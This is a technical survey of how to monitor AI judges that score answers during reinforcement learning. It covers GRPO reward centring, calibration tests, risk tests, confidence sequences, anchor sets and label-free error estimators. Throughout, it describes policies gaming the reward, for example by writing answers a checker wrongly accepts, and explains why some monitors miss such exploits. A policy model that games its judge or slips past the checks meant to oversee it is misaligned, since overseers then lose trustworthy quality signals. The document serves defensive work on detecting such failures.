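Suppose a judge gives four answers to one prompt scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, and GRPO trains the policy on each score's difference from that average: +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. If the judge starts adding 0.1 to every score, the average rises to 0.7 but the differences stay the same, so the policy receives the same training signal. However, a developer who reports the judge's average score as the policy's quality now overstates it by 0.1.

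The offset can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the algorithm centres each group separately, but it must be the same for every answer within a group. Centring would not remove a bonus for long answers, for example, so the policy would learn to write longer answers.

A false acceptance rate is not a uniform offset, since it raises the scores of wrong answers only. Gupta and Joshi give the arithmetic for a judge whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Let a be the false acceptance rate and b the share of right answers that the judge rejects. A wrong answer earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. Centring removes the common part, a, and leaves a gap between right and wrong answers of

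J = 1 − a − b,

known as Youden's index. In the simplified variant, J falls from 0.58 to 0.38 at w = 4 and 0.15 at w = 16. The signal weakens but still points the right way. GRPO also divides by the spread of scores in the group, which changes the size of the signal again.

Gupta and Joshi report that when mistakes are random in this way, the policy learns more slowly as J shrinks, drifts when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative, both in theory and in experiments on code generation. Mistakes that the policy can trigger at will are different. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

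The average score can also be right when the training signal is gone. If half the answers to a prompt are right and the judge gives each one 0.5, its average is correct, but every score's difference from the average is zero. A test of average bias therefore can't show whether the judge still distinguishes good answers from bad ones, though it suits a developer who uses the judge to report quality.

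### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, developed such a test for comparing language models with one another.

1. Collect reference labels on a small share of one policy's answers, and fit a function f that converts a judge's score into the label it predicts on average. The function can also take in other features, such as the length of the answer.
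2. For each new policy, collect reference labels on a small sample of its answers. Subtract f from each label to get a *residual*.
3. Test whether the mean residual is zero. If it is not, fit a new function for that policy or decline to report its absolute quality.

The mean residual is the policy's true average quality minus the average quality the calibrated judge predicts, so a negative value means the judge overestimates that quality.

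The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, was the judge, and the reference labels came from GPT-5, not from people. Both scored answers from 0 to 100 under the same instructions, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. The test used labels for 25% of answers, or about 1,240 per policy if it covered all the prompts. Because there were four new policies to test, each test used a 1.25% significance level.

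A smaller experiment used 257 programming problems, where unit tests supplied the reference labels. The base policy was GPT-4o and the judge was GPT-4o mini.

| Experiment | New policy | Difference from the base policy | Mean residual | Did the calibration carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Clone | Random seed | About 0 | Yes |
| Arena | Premium | Larger model (405B) | About 0 | Yes |
| Arena | Prompt-engineered | System prompt | About 0 | Yes |
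| Arena | Unhelpful | Told to confuse and mislead | −0.31 | No (p < 0.001) |
| Code | Enhanced | Expert prompt | Not significant | Yes |
| Code | Terse | Minimal prompt | Not significant | Yes |
| Code | Mini | GPT-4o mini, same model as the judge | −0.065 | No (p = 0.006) |
| Code | Unhelpful | Deliberately buggy | −0.280 | No (p < 0.001) |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure of the mini policy to a model judging its own work. That is plausible, but this policy also wrote worse code than the base policy, passing the tests 80.9% of the time instead of 87.4%. Its bugs may have been hard for any judge to spot, and the experiment did not include a second judge, which would be needed to separate this explanation from self-preference.

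They also write that the Arena failure did not change the ranking, because the unhelpful policy's corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the others' values of about 0.75. But if 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected one would be about 0.79, and the judge would have ranked the unhelpful policy above the others. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate and the true value is about 0.17.

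None of these policies was trained against the judge, so the experiments show that the test can detect a crude change, but not how well it would work on a policy optimized against the judge. GPT-5 may also make some of the same mistakes as the smaller judge, and the residuals would not show these.

The constructed example gives some idea of how the test would behave in training. In the simplified variant, f is 0.83 for an accepted answer and 0.25 for a rejected one. At w = 4 the judge accepts 85.7% of answers, so the predicted accuracy is 0.857 × 0.83 + 0.143 × 0.25 = 0.75. This equals the actual accuracy. The mean residual is zero at every w, even as the false acceptance rate approaches 1.

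When the rare extra-high-scoring kind is restored, the judge becomes too generous. The simpler version of the method requires f never to fall as the score rises, so it cannot learn that the highest score marks a wrong answer, and it gives every accepted answer 0.83. The mean residual is −0.03 at w = 4 and −0.16 at w = 16.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. At w = 16, a test at the 5% level would detect the bias about two times in three with 50 labels and almost always with 200. At w = 4, it would detect the bias only about one time in five, even with 200 labels. A pass therefore means little unless readers know how large a bias the test could have detected.

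The test would need two changes to serve as a monitor during training. First, it would need to become a risk test, which would raise an alarm only if the judge overestimated quality by more than a set tolerance. Its current null hypothesis is that the mean residual is exactly zero, so with enough labels it would also raise an alarm over a trivial bias or a judge that had become too strict. Second, a developer who checks repeatedly would need a confidence sequence in place of the t-test.

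### Why calibration can fail on identical prompts

All the policies in the Arena experiment answered the same prompts, yet the calibration failed for one policy. Landesberg and Narayan use "distribution shift" only for a change of prompts, so they call this case a "transport failure". That policy writes a different kind of answer, and the judge may be biased towards that kind.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much the same event as covariate shift. Both descriptions are right, because they hold different things fixed. In the original constructed example at w = 16:

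- **Given the full text of the answer**, nothing about correctness has changed. Every answer that was wrong at the start is still wrong, and the policy only gives some answers more often. This is covariate shift.
- **Given only the judge's verdict**, the relation has changed. An accepted answer was right 83% of the time at the start and is right 67% of the time now, because more of the accepted answers are of the rare wrong kind.
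- **Given the judge's exact score**, the relation is stable again. An answer scoring 1 is right 85% of the time throughout, and an answer scoring 2 is never right.

The type of shift matters for repair. If the relation between score and correctness is stable, the developer can keep using the old calibration, provided it was accurate for every score. If the relation has changed, the old labels give a biased estimate however many there are, unless the developer finds a feature that explains the change or reweights the old answers by how probable they have become. But Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the alarm should not depend on the type of shift, because either type can be harmless and developers usually can't verify which one they face.

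### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance can be absolute or relative. If a judge's error starts at 0.20, an absolute tolerance of 0.05 and a relative tolerance of 25% both let it rise to 0.25. If the error starts at 0.02, the absolute tolerance lets it rise to 0.07, but the relative tolerance lets it rise only to 0.025. The relative tolerance therefore better protects the reliability of a good judge, but it requires many labels. It takes about 3,100 labels just to reduce the standard error of a 2% error rate to 0.0025, half the allowed rise.

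Either number should come from costs. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that needless alarms cause delays and make deployment more expensive, and in training, a pause leaves hardware idle while people label answers. Let K be the cost of a pause, c the cost of training for one step with judge error one point too high, and T the number of steps until the next chance to stop. Continuing with an excess of Δ points costs cΔT, so a pause pays for itself when

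Δ > K/(cT).

In a hypothetical example, if a pause costs $10,000, each point of excess error costs $100 per step, and the next check is 20 steps away, the break-even tolerance is 5 points. Frequent checkpoints make a bad stretch easier to undo, which lowers c, the cost per point per step, and justifies a larger tolerance, while longer gaps between checks justify a smaller one.

The cost c is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Measured runs give only a rough estimate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. That would support a fixed limit on judge error between 8% and 19%, but Gupta and Joshi caution that accuracy measured on a fixed set predicts the outcome only coarsely. The judge in the simplified variant improves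 its policy with an error of 20%, which is above that range.

The alarm threshold includes a calibration margin on top of the tolerance, so in the constructed example the threshold of 0.293 is 9.3 points above the original error. If a developer calculates that the break-even rise is 5 points, the alarm will usually come too late unless they get more calibration labels or lower the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance makes the alarm sound earlier, but the 5% guarantee then no longer covers rises between the new tolerance and the break-even point.

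### Errors in a small slice of prompts

An average over all prompts can hide a complete failure on some of them. Suppose 5% of prompts concern geometry, and judge error on these rises from 0.20 to 0.80 while staying at 0.20 elsewhere. Overall judge error rises by 3 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points. At that tolerance, the judge could be wrong about every answer to up to 6% of prompts without the shift counting as harmful.

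Something similar can happen to the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained on self-generated rewards. Together, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy stayed flat or rose, presumably because they became more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

One remedy is to run a separate risk test on each slice, such as a subject or a language. Landesberg and Narayan likewise recommend separate residual tests for subgroups, and for bands of the judge's score, where overestimates and underestimates might otherwise cancel out. But each extra test makes a false alarm more likely. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

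The *Bonferroni correction* divides the false-alarm probability by the number of tests, so each of 20 slices gets 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5% whether or not the tests are independent. Because Hoeffding's margin depends on the logarithm of that probability, each margin grows by only about a third. Keeping the original margin would take about 80% more labels per slice.

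The main difficulty is that small slices contain few labels. A random sample of 1,000 answers includes about 50 from a 5% slice. With 50 calibration labels, 50 current labels and the Bonferroni correction, the two margins are 26 points each, and the test alarms only when judge error in that slice has risen by about 57 points. The test would barely detect the geometry failure. Sampling more answers from small slices helps, as long as the developer weights each slice by its actual share of answers when estimating the overall error.

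The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is an alternative that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It detects more when many slices have gone wrong, and it suits a developer who will investigate every flagged slice. A developer who stops the whole run at the first alarm has more reason to use Bonferroni.

Both corrections need a list of slices, but the policy may exploit the judge in a way that spreads errors across all the slices instead of concentrating them in a few. Choosing slices after looking at the labels would invalidate the guarantee, though a suspicious pattern in one batch can be used to define a new slice to test on the next batch.

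### If judge error rises but quality does not fall

In some of Wang's runs, the false acceptance rate more than doubled while accuracy on held-out problems stayed about the same. Whether this should trigger an alarm depends on what the developers want to prevent.

The argument against raising an alarm is that nothing has gone wrong with the policy. Training against a judge is supposed to remove the mistakes that the judge can recognise. The judge misses more of the mistakes that remain, so its false acceptance rate rises even when the policy improves. A high rate can also persist without harming the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky tests, which accepted some wrong programs, raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. Stopping that run would have had no benefit, since the accepted wrong programs did not become more common over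 800 steps. This was apparently because the policy could not learn to trigger the tests' mistakes.

The case for an alarm is that developers may also use the judge's scores to choose a checkpoint, filter data or report progress. Errors in the scores can mislead them in these uses even when the policy is no worse. Flat quality is also a poor result for a run that was supposed to improve the policy, and quality may later fall. Average accuracy can also stay level while the policy loses the ability to solve whole classes of problems, as in the study of self-generated rewards.

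Falling quality, or a rising share of wrong answers among accepted ones, is a reason to stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the false acceptance rate rises while quality holds steady, that is a reason to stop trusting the judge's scores as a measure of quality and to check whether more training is worth the computing time. In the simplified variant, accuracy cannot exceed 0.83 however long training continues, and it is already 0.81 at w = 16. An alarm then would save computing time but would not prevent any damage.

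## How does monitoring keep up when the policy or the judge keeps changing?

A risk test can need hundreds or thousands of human labels, and training continues while people supply them. A monitor therefore usually has to combine labels from many versions of the policy. The simplest way is to average the judge's error over every label since monitoring began, which estimates the *running risk*. But after a long period of low error, this average stays low even when the judge has recently become much worse.

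### How a good past hides a recent rise

Suppose that judge error in the constructed example is 0.20 for the first 1,000 labels, then jumps to 0.33, its value at w = 16. After another 100 labels, the running risk is only 0.21. It takes about 620 labels after the jump to pass 0.25, the most the tolerance allows.

In general, if judge error keeps its original value for T labels and then rises by Δ, the running risk passes the tolerance ε after

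Tε / (Δ − ε)

more labels. Doubling the good period doubles the wait.

A monitor that raises no alarm during this wait is working correctly, because the null hypothesis that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for drifting data is still true: the running risk has never exceeded the tolerance. Once the null becomes false, the test needs more labels to detect it, because the running risk has to exceed the alarm threshold of 0.293 by a margin. The table gives both waits, counted in labels after the jump, using the closed-form bound by Howard and colleagues and 1,000 calibration labels.

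| Labels before the jump | Jump to 0.33: running risk passes 0.25 | Jump to 0.33: test alarms | Jump to 0.59: running risk passes 0.25 | Jump to 0.59: test alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at once | 3,050 | at once | 43 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 7,650 | 150 | 590 |
| 5,000 | 3,100 | 21,500 | 730 | 2,150 |

A gradual rise in judge error can escape detection entirely. If people label the same number of answers at every step of the 100-step run, judge error averages 0.23 and the running risk never passes 0.25, even though judge error itself passes 0.25 at step 74 and ends at 0.33. Labelling every answer would not help. If training continued with w fixed at 16, the running risk would not pass 0.25 until around step 125.

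The running risk is still the right quantity for deciding, for example, whether to keep a data set that the judge filtered over the whole run, but it is a poor measure of whether the next training step is safe.

### A fresh test at each checkpoint

A developer can avoid dilution by throwing away old labels and testing each checkpoint separately. Each test then measures only the current judge error.

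The false-alarm budget now has to cover several tests. The developer computes the calibration bound only once, so it keeps its full 2.5% share, but ten checkpoints would have to split the other 2.5%, leaving 0.25% each. With Hoeffding's inequality and each checkpoint tested only once, this raises the number of labels needed from 1,300 to 2,100 at w = 16, and from 21 to 34 at w = 64.

Discarding the labels requires far more labeling than dividing the budget. Ten checkpoints with 2,100 labels each require 21,000 labels. With only 200 labels per checkpoint, the test alarms only if the observed error exceeds about 0.42, which is well above the judge's true error at any point in the 100-step run.

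Developers who don't know how many checkpoints there will be can give the kth checkpoint a share of the error budget proportional to 1/k², but later checkpoints then get very little. The hundredth would need about 3.6 times as many labels as a single test that used the whole budget.

### Sliding windows

A sliding window keeps the most recent labels and drops older ones, so it responds to changes faster than the running risk without discarding every earlier label at each checkpoint. Its length is hard to choose. If the judge's true error is 0.20, the observed error exceeds 0.25 by chance in about 19% of 50-label windows, so a developer who used 0.25 as the alarm threshold would soon get a false alarm.

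*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* measured this trade-off on an image classifier that was trained on everyday photographs and had to flag pictures unlike them. The researchers mixed in pictures of house numbers, raising their share by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. They monitored 101 flagging thresholds over 50 runs, with one labelled picture per step. An alarm counted as false if it came before the error rate passed 10%, and the false-alarm limit was also 10%.

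The table compares a plain average of recent errors with the paper's betting test. Delay is the average number of steps from the true violation to the alarm. The other columns give the share of settings with too many false alarms.

| Window | Plain average: delay | Plain average: settings over the limit | Betting test: delay | Betting test: settings over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
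| 200 steps | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| 10 steps | 37 | 73% | 394 | 0% |

The plain average raised alarms very quickly with a short window, but largely because noise triggered them. A 200-step window cut the betting test's delay by more than a third, and even shorter windows gave almost no further improvement.

Windows helped most after a long healthy period. In another experiment, a model predicted the condition of a ship's turbine, which started healthy and slowly wore out. Without a window, the betting test took an average of 1,416 steps to detect that the error rate had passed 10%. A 200-step window cut that average to 419.

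### Betting against a limit on current error

Unlike a test of the running risk, this betting test has the null hypothesis that the expected error at each step, given everything before it, has stayed within a fixed limit. A single step above the limit makes the null hypothesis false, however low the average error is.

The test uses the same betting game as for a fixed policy, played against this limit. It needs a loss with a known maximum and a label at each step. The guarantee holds even if the cases are not independent, and whether the shift is sudden, slow or repeated, so it also covers a policy that adapts to its judge.

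A stricter null hypothesis alone does not make detection fast. In the paper's approximate formula, the worst-case delay grows with the length of the good period, because a bettor who keeps betting during that period loses money and has to win it back.

The experiments used a bettor whose stake drops to zero whenever the average error so far is below the alarm threshold. This prevents most of the losses from betting while the error is low, but when the error rises, the earlier labels dilute the new ones in the average and delay betting. In a constructed example, after 1,000 labels at an error of 0.20, the average takes nearly 2,500 more labels at 0.33 to reach the threshold of 0.293, and the bettor stakes nothing until then. If the stake depends only on the last 200 labels, betting resumes after about 140 labels at the higher error.

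The false-alarm proof covers a window used to set the stake, because a stake may depend on past labels in any way. It does not cover a window that also removes old losses from the bettor's money, since that amounts to starting many new games without putting up money for them. The experiments produced no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the streams were short.

More labels per step also shorten the delay. With a window of 50 steps, labelling ten pictures at each step instead of one cut the betting test's delay from 349 steps to 176, but used about five times as many labels over the delay. The extra labels may be worthwhile during training, if each step of delay makes the policy worse.

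### Many overlapping tests

The length of a fixed window has to be chosen without knowing how large a rise in judge error will be or when it will happen. A short window can detect a large jump but has too few labels to detect a small one. As an alternative, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new risk test at every time point, keeping all of them running, and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. Whenever judge error rises, one of the tests will have just started, so its data won't be diluted by earlier results from when error was low.

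*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses a closely related method. An ordinary confidence sequence starts with the first label and moves forwards. A backward confidence sequence starts with the latest label and works back, giving intervals for the average of the last label, the last two, the last three and so on. The method builds a new backward sequence whenever a label arrives, and raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences have no value in common.

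To detect only increases in error, the method needs just an upper bound from the forward sequence and lower bounds from the backward one. Unmodified, it would eventually raise an alarm for an increase of any size. A developer monitoring an AI judge could turn it into a risk test by replacing the forward bound with the calibration bound plus the tolerance. The alarm would sound if, for any k, the lower bound from the last k labels exceeded that sum, 0.293.

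Shekhar and Ramdas prove that when the original value is known, the average delay is at most about three times the number of labels a new confidence sequence would need to exclude that value, however long the good period lasted. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a rise twice as large takes about a quarter as many labels to detect. With a risk test, the delay depends on how far the risk is above the alarm threshold.

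Their simulations show the same pattern. In one illustrated run, the average of a noisy measurement rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came 464 observations later. They also tested the harmful-shift version on a simple classifier whose error rose by about 16 points, but not on a model trained against the one under test.

After the alarm, the same calculation can also estimate when the change began, which suggests a checkpoint to return to. The estimate is the point where the forward and backward intervals are furthest apart. It was usually close in simulations, but it has no proven guarantee.

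### From "probably never" to "rarely"

A single risk test can have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But if a monitor keeps starting new, overlapping tests, each with that same chance, it will eventually raise one. The usual guarantee is therefore a long *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing is wrong.

Shekhar and Ramdas show that if each confidence sequence has a failure probability of α, the average run length of their method (the expected number of labels before a false alarm) is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 labels requires an α of about 0.00005, far below the 0.025 used for a single test, so each test needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

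In the constructed example, overlapping tests using the closed-form bound with this α need about 5,400 labels to detect a jump in the judge's error to 0.33, and about 80 to detect a jump to 0.59. A single test that began exactly at the jump would need 3,050 and 43. But if the jump comes after 5,000 labels at an error of 0.20, the test of the running risk needs 21,500 and 2,150. Overlapping tests are therefore slower than the test of the running risk if the judge is bad from the start, and much faster if it goes bad late.

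Shekhar and Ramdas also study a method that uses only a forward sequence and keeps the stronger guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is small. For a change of fixed size, its delay grows roughly with the square root of the good period once that period is long. The delay of the running-risk test grows faster, in direct proportion to the good period, because the average also has to climb past the tolerance.

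The weaker guarantee is less of a drawback for a training run, because the run ends. The chance of a false alarm within N labels is at most about Nα, so a run with 1,000 labels has at most a 5% chance at this α, plus the 2.5% for the calibration bound. The difference between the guarantees matters more to developers who monitor many runs or one deployed judge indefinitely.

The proof for backward confidence sequences assumes independent observations, but observations made during training are not independent. Starting an ordinary forward test at each time point is safer because forward confidence sequences can be valid without independence.

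### When the judge itself changes

So far the judge has stayed the same while the policy changed, but the provider of a rented judge may update it without notice.

*Who Drifted* studies a deployed product monitored by a strong AI judge. The judge scores a sample of the product's answers, and an alarm sounds if the scores fall. A fall could mean that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. To detect changes in the judge, the paper uses an *anchor set*, a fixed set of human-labelled answers.

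1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 human-labelled answers and record the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. After every fifth product answer, pick one anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Run a betting test on the gap. The null hypothesis is that its average has not changed in either direction.
4. Run a separate betting test on whether the judge's scores for the product have fallen. A cheaper judge scores every answer, which reduces the number of strong-judge scores needed.
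5. If neither test alarms, report "none". If the product test alarms, wait a set number of further answers for the anchor test. Report "judge" if the anchor test has alarmed by then, and "system" otherwise. An anchor alarm without a product alarm also means "judge".

The anchors and their human labels never change, so only a change in the judge can shift the distribution of the gap between its scores and those labels. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the product test may raise an alarm before the anchor test does.

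The experiments used 1,498 assistant responses and 1,498 summaries. Each run drew a stream of 1,200 answers and introduced a change after the first 300. Each condition had 60 runs, and each test had a 10% false-alarm limit.

In one condition, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on most measures. The anchor test raised an alarm in all 60 runs on assistant responses, typically about 500 answers after the change, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. Another comparison in the paper lists a 97% detection rate on assistant responses, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 answers, the test detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each data set.

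The new version of the judge never caused a false "system" verdict, partly because the product test responds only to falling scores and the new version gave higher ones.

In a harder test, the researchers gave the original judge a stricter prompt, telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. On assistant responses, this lowered average scores on four of five measures by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other ten. In half of all the runs the product had also become worse, but the researchers still counted "judge" as the correct answer because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy.

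With a wait of only 50 answers, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of the 120 runs. On summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores more, a wait of 300 answers gave the right verdict in every run. The paper reports this as 240 of 240 runs, although its table contains only 120.

Simpler tests did poorly on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams, and when the judge did change, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, kept false alarms to 8% with a threshold tuned on unchanged streams, but it caught the new judge version in only 8% of runs on assistant responses.

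### What the anchor test measures

The anchor test is a raw shift test applied to the judge, because its null hypothesis is that the average gap stays the same. It would also flag a new version of the judge that agreed better with people. To detect only harmful updates, a developer would need to measure the judge's error on the anchors and add a tolerance.

An average gap can also hide large changes. When the judge's version changed, 30% of its correctness scores for assistant responses changed, but the average score moved by less than 0.01. For a judge that accepts or rejects, measuring how often it disagrees with people on the anchors would reveal errors that cancel out in an average gap.

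The false-alarm proof also assumes that an unchanged judge would have exactly the same average gap if it re-scored the anchors. A judge that samples its answers can give different scores to the same text, so one initial round of scoring measures the gap only approximately. With enough re-scoring, that error could trigger a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error, and adding a small tolerance to the test would allow for the rest.

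Some judges change on purpose, such as the self-grading model in *DeepSeek-V4*. An anchor test for any change would alarm constantly there.

Developers who run a frozen judge on their own hardware have little need for anchors to detect an update, because they can check whether the weights, prompt or sampling settings have changed.

### Why anchors miss harm caused by the policy

In the constructed example, suppose the anchors come from the starting policy and the judge stays frozen. The judge disagrees with people on the same 20% of anchors at w = 1 and w = 64, but its error on the policy's current answers rises from 20% to 59%. Adding more of these anchors or re-scoring them more often would not reveal the rise, because the policy no longer writes answers in the same proportions as the anchor set.

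The other test in *Who Drifted* would not reveal it either, because that test checks for falling scores and a policy that exploits its judge gets rising scores. By w = 16, the judge accepts 97% of answers instead of 60%, so the method would most likely report "none".

A monitor for training therefore needs on-policy labels as well as anchors. The combination of results helps to identify the cause.

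| Judge error on anchors | Judge error on current answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Within tolerance | No harmful change detected |
| Steady | Above tolerance | The policy has moved towards answers that the judge gets wrong |
| Changed | Within tolerance | The judge has changed, without harm to its current verdicts so far |
| Changed | Above tolerance | The judge has changed, and the policy may also have moved |

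If the judge's error rate rises after both the policy and the judge have changed, the developer can have the old judge re-score the answers that people have just labelled. If the old judge makes about as many mistakes as the new one, the change in the policy is enough to explain the rise. This check needs no further human labels, but it needs access to the old judge.

The developer can add newly labelled answers to the anchor set so that it covers newer kinds of answer. The expanded set needs a new baseline because its mix of answers has changed. *Who Drifted* also recommends refreshing the human labels from time to time in case the standard of quality has changed. If people relabel some old anchors without seeing the earlier labels, any systematic difference between the old and new labels shows that the human standard has changed.

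### What to do after an alarm

The sensible first response is to pause training, because each further update may reinforce the answers the judge gets wrong. If the monitor can estimate when the rise began, the developer can keep an earlier checkpoint to restart from.

Next, people should label a new random sample of the current policy's answers. The labels that set off the alarm tend to overstate the rise, since an unusually bad run of labels makes an alarm more likely. A new sample gives a fairer estimate of the problem's size and may show that the alarm was false. Reading the wrong answers that the judge accepted also helps show what the policy has learned to exploit.

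How to fix a judge depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Recalibrating the judge means changing how its scores translate into rewards or estimates of quality. This would work in the constructed example, where new labels would show that answers scoring 2 are always wrong. Giving them a reward of 0 would remove the incentive to write them. If right and wrong answers receive the same scores, recalibration alone can't separate them, and the developer has to retrain the judge, give it more information or replace it.

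If a judge gives graded scores, the developer can also monitor several acceptance thresholds in parallel, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* does for its classifier. The same human labels can be used for every threshold. When one threshold fails, the developer can switch to one that hasn't, and if they all fail, the model needs an update. But the false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, and it does not show that a threshold that hasn't failed is safe. In the constructed example, a stricter threshold would be worse because the highest-scoring answers are the wrong ones.

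After any repair, the test has to restart with a new baseline because its old bounds and winnings describe the previous judge. Suppose the developer repairs the judge at w = 16 so that it rejects the extra-high-scoring answers, and judge error on the current policy's answers falls from 0.33 to 0.12. If the monitor kept the old limit of 0.25, error could double before the shift counted as harmful.

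The new baseline needs labels that were not used in the repair, so the developer should divide the labels between retraining and calibration. Human labels on older answers are still usable if the standard has not changed. Rescoring those answers with the new judge shows whether the repair made the judge worse on kinds of answers it used to handle well.

Restarting the monitor after each alarm without repairing the judge is dangerous, because each restart accepts the judge's current error as normal. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, error can climb from 0.20 to 0.25, then 0.30, then 0.35. An upper limit on judge error that stays the same through every restart prevents this.

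Each restart also adds to the chance of a false alarm. A developer who wants to keep that chance within 5% for the whole run can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance at each restart, but each new test will then need more labels.

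## Can a rise in error be detected with few or no human labels?

A risk test needs human labels on the current policy's answers, but developers use an AI judge so that they can collect fewer human labels. In the constructed example, detecting the harmful shift at w = 16 takes more than 1,000 labels. Developers can try to predict the judge's errors without any labels, or they can collect a few labels and get more information from each one.

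### Predicting the judge's errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to run without new labels. A second model, the *error estimator*, predicts where the monitored model is wrong. For an AI judge that accepts or rejects answers, the method would work as follows.

1. Collect human labels on the starting policy's answers and record where the judge was wrong. Use half of these answers to train the error estimator, which reads a prompt and an answer and estimates how likely the judge is to be wrong.
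2. Use the other half to choose a cutoff, and flag every answer whose estimate exceeds it. Some flags will be mistaken, because the judge was right about those answers. Among the cutoffs that keep mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20% of all flags, choose the one that catches the most errors.
3. During training, run the estimator on every new answer and track the share it flags.
4. Raise an alarm when that share has risen by more than the tolerance, after allowing for mistaken flags and sampling error.

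The estimator only needs to rank answers roughly from safe to risky. In tests on four tabular data sets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The chosen cutoffs still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and after the data shifted, mistaken flags almost always made up less than 25% of all flags.

The false-alarm guarantee comes from splitting judge error into two parts:

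judge error = flagged errors + unflagged errors ≥ flagged errors = all flags − mistaken flags.

Counting mistaken flags requires labels, so Amoukou and colleagues assume that these flags make up no larger a share of all answers than they did at calibration. Subtracting that calibration share from the current share of answers flagged gives a lower bound on the judge's error rate. If the assumption holds, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the chosen limit.

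The bound leaves out unflagged errors. Leaving them out cannot cause false alarms, because those errors can only raise the true figure. But it also means that a rise in unflagged errors, however large, cannot set off the alarm.

### How well it worked on ordinary shifts

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that treats the average of the estimator's predictions as the true error. Both experiments used a tolerance of zero.

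| Experiment | Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed shifts, four data sets | Share flagged | 83% | 11% |
| Constructed shifts, four data sets | Average prediction | 67% | 41% |
| US census data | Share flagged | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census data | Average prediction | 1% | 19% |

In the constructed shifts, most examples of some group were removed from the main model's training data, and the group then reappeared after deployment. In the census experiment, each model was trained to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and then tested on other states and years.

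The detection rates of 83% and 48% rest on different definitions of a harmful shift. The first experiment counted a shift as harmful only if the same test with true labels would have detected it, while the second counted any rise in error, however small. The constructed shifts also favoured the estimator. The researchers removed the group only from the main model's training data, so the estimator's data still contained labelled examples of the cases that later became common.

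### What an optimized policy does to the estimator

An error estimator learns from the starting policy's answers, and policy training may favour answers that were rare or absent among them. In the constructed example, an estimator might flag every error except the rare wrong answers that get an extra-high score, and never flag an answer that the judge got right. At the start it would catch 19 of every 20 errors, far better than the estimators in the experiments above.

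| | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 16 | w = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 20% | 21% | 33% | 59% |
| Share of answers flagged | 19% | 16% | 12% | 7% |

The share of flagged answers falls while judge error nearly triples. A developer relying on the estimator would conclude that the judge was becoming more accurate. The alarm never goes off, though the false-alarm guarantee still holds because there are no mistaken flags.

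If the estimator recognised the rare kind of answer, the flagged share would equal judge error in every column, and the method would work without new labels. A training set of 500 labelled answers would include about five of the rare kind, which might be enough if the extra-high score distinguishes them from other answers. In the variant where the rare kind starts at 0.01% of answers, the training set would probably include none.

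A developer who can predict a type of mistake before training has good reason to fix the judge first. Because of this selection effect, the mistakes left for the policy to exploit are disproportionately ones the estimator doesn't account for.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since none of the shifts that Amoukou and colleagues tested came from optimization against the monitored model. The argument is also weaker if the estimator can use information that the old labels don't contain. In Wang's experiments, a judge from a different model family accepted few of the wrong answers that the judge used in training had accepted. An estimator built on a different model might likewise detect an exploit without any labelled examples of it.

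Training could also cause false alarms by making mistaken flags more common. Suppose the estimator flags long answers because the judge often got them wrong at calibration. If the policy starts writing longer answers that the judge evaluates well, the flagged share rises but judge error doesn't. Amoukou and colleagues consider a large increase in mistaken flags unlikely, because the shift would have to target cases with low true error and high estimated error. But a policy whose answers grow longer as it improves could cause such a shift without any intent to fool the monitor.

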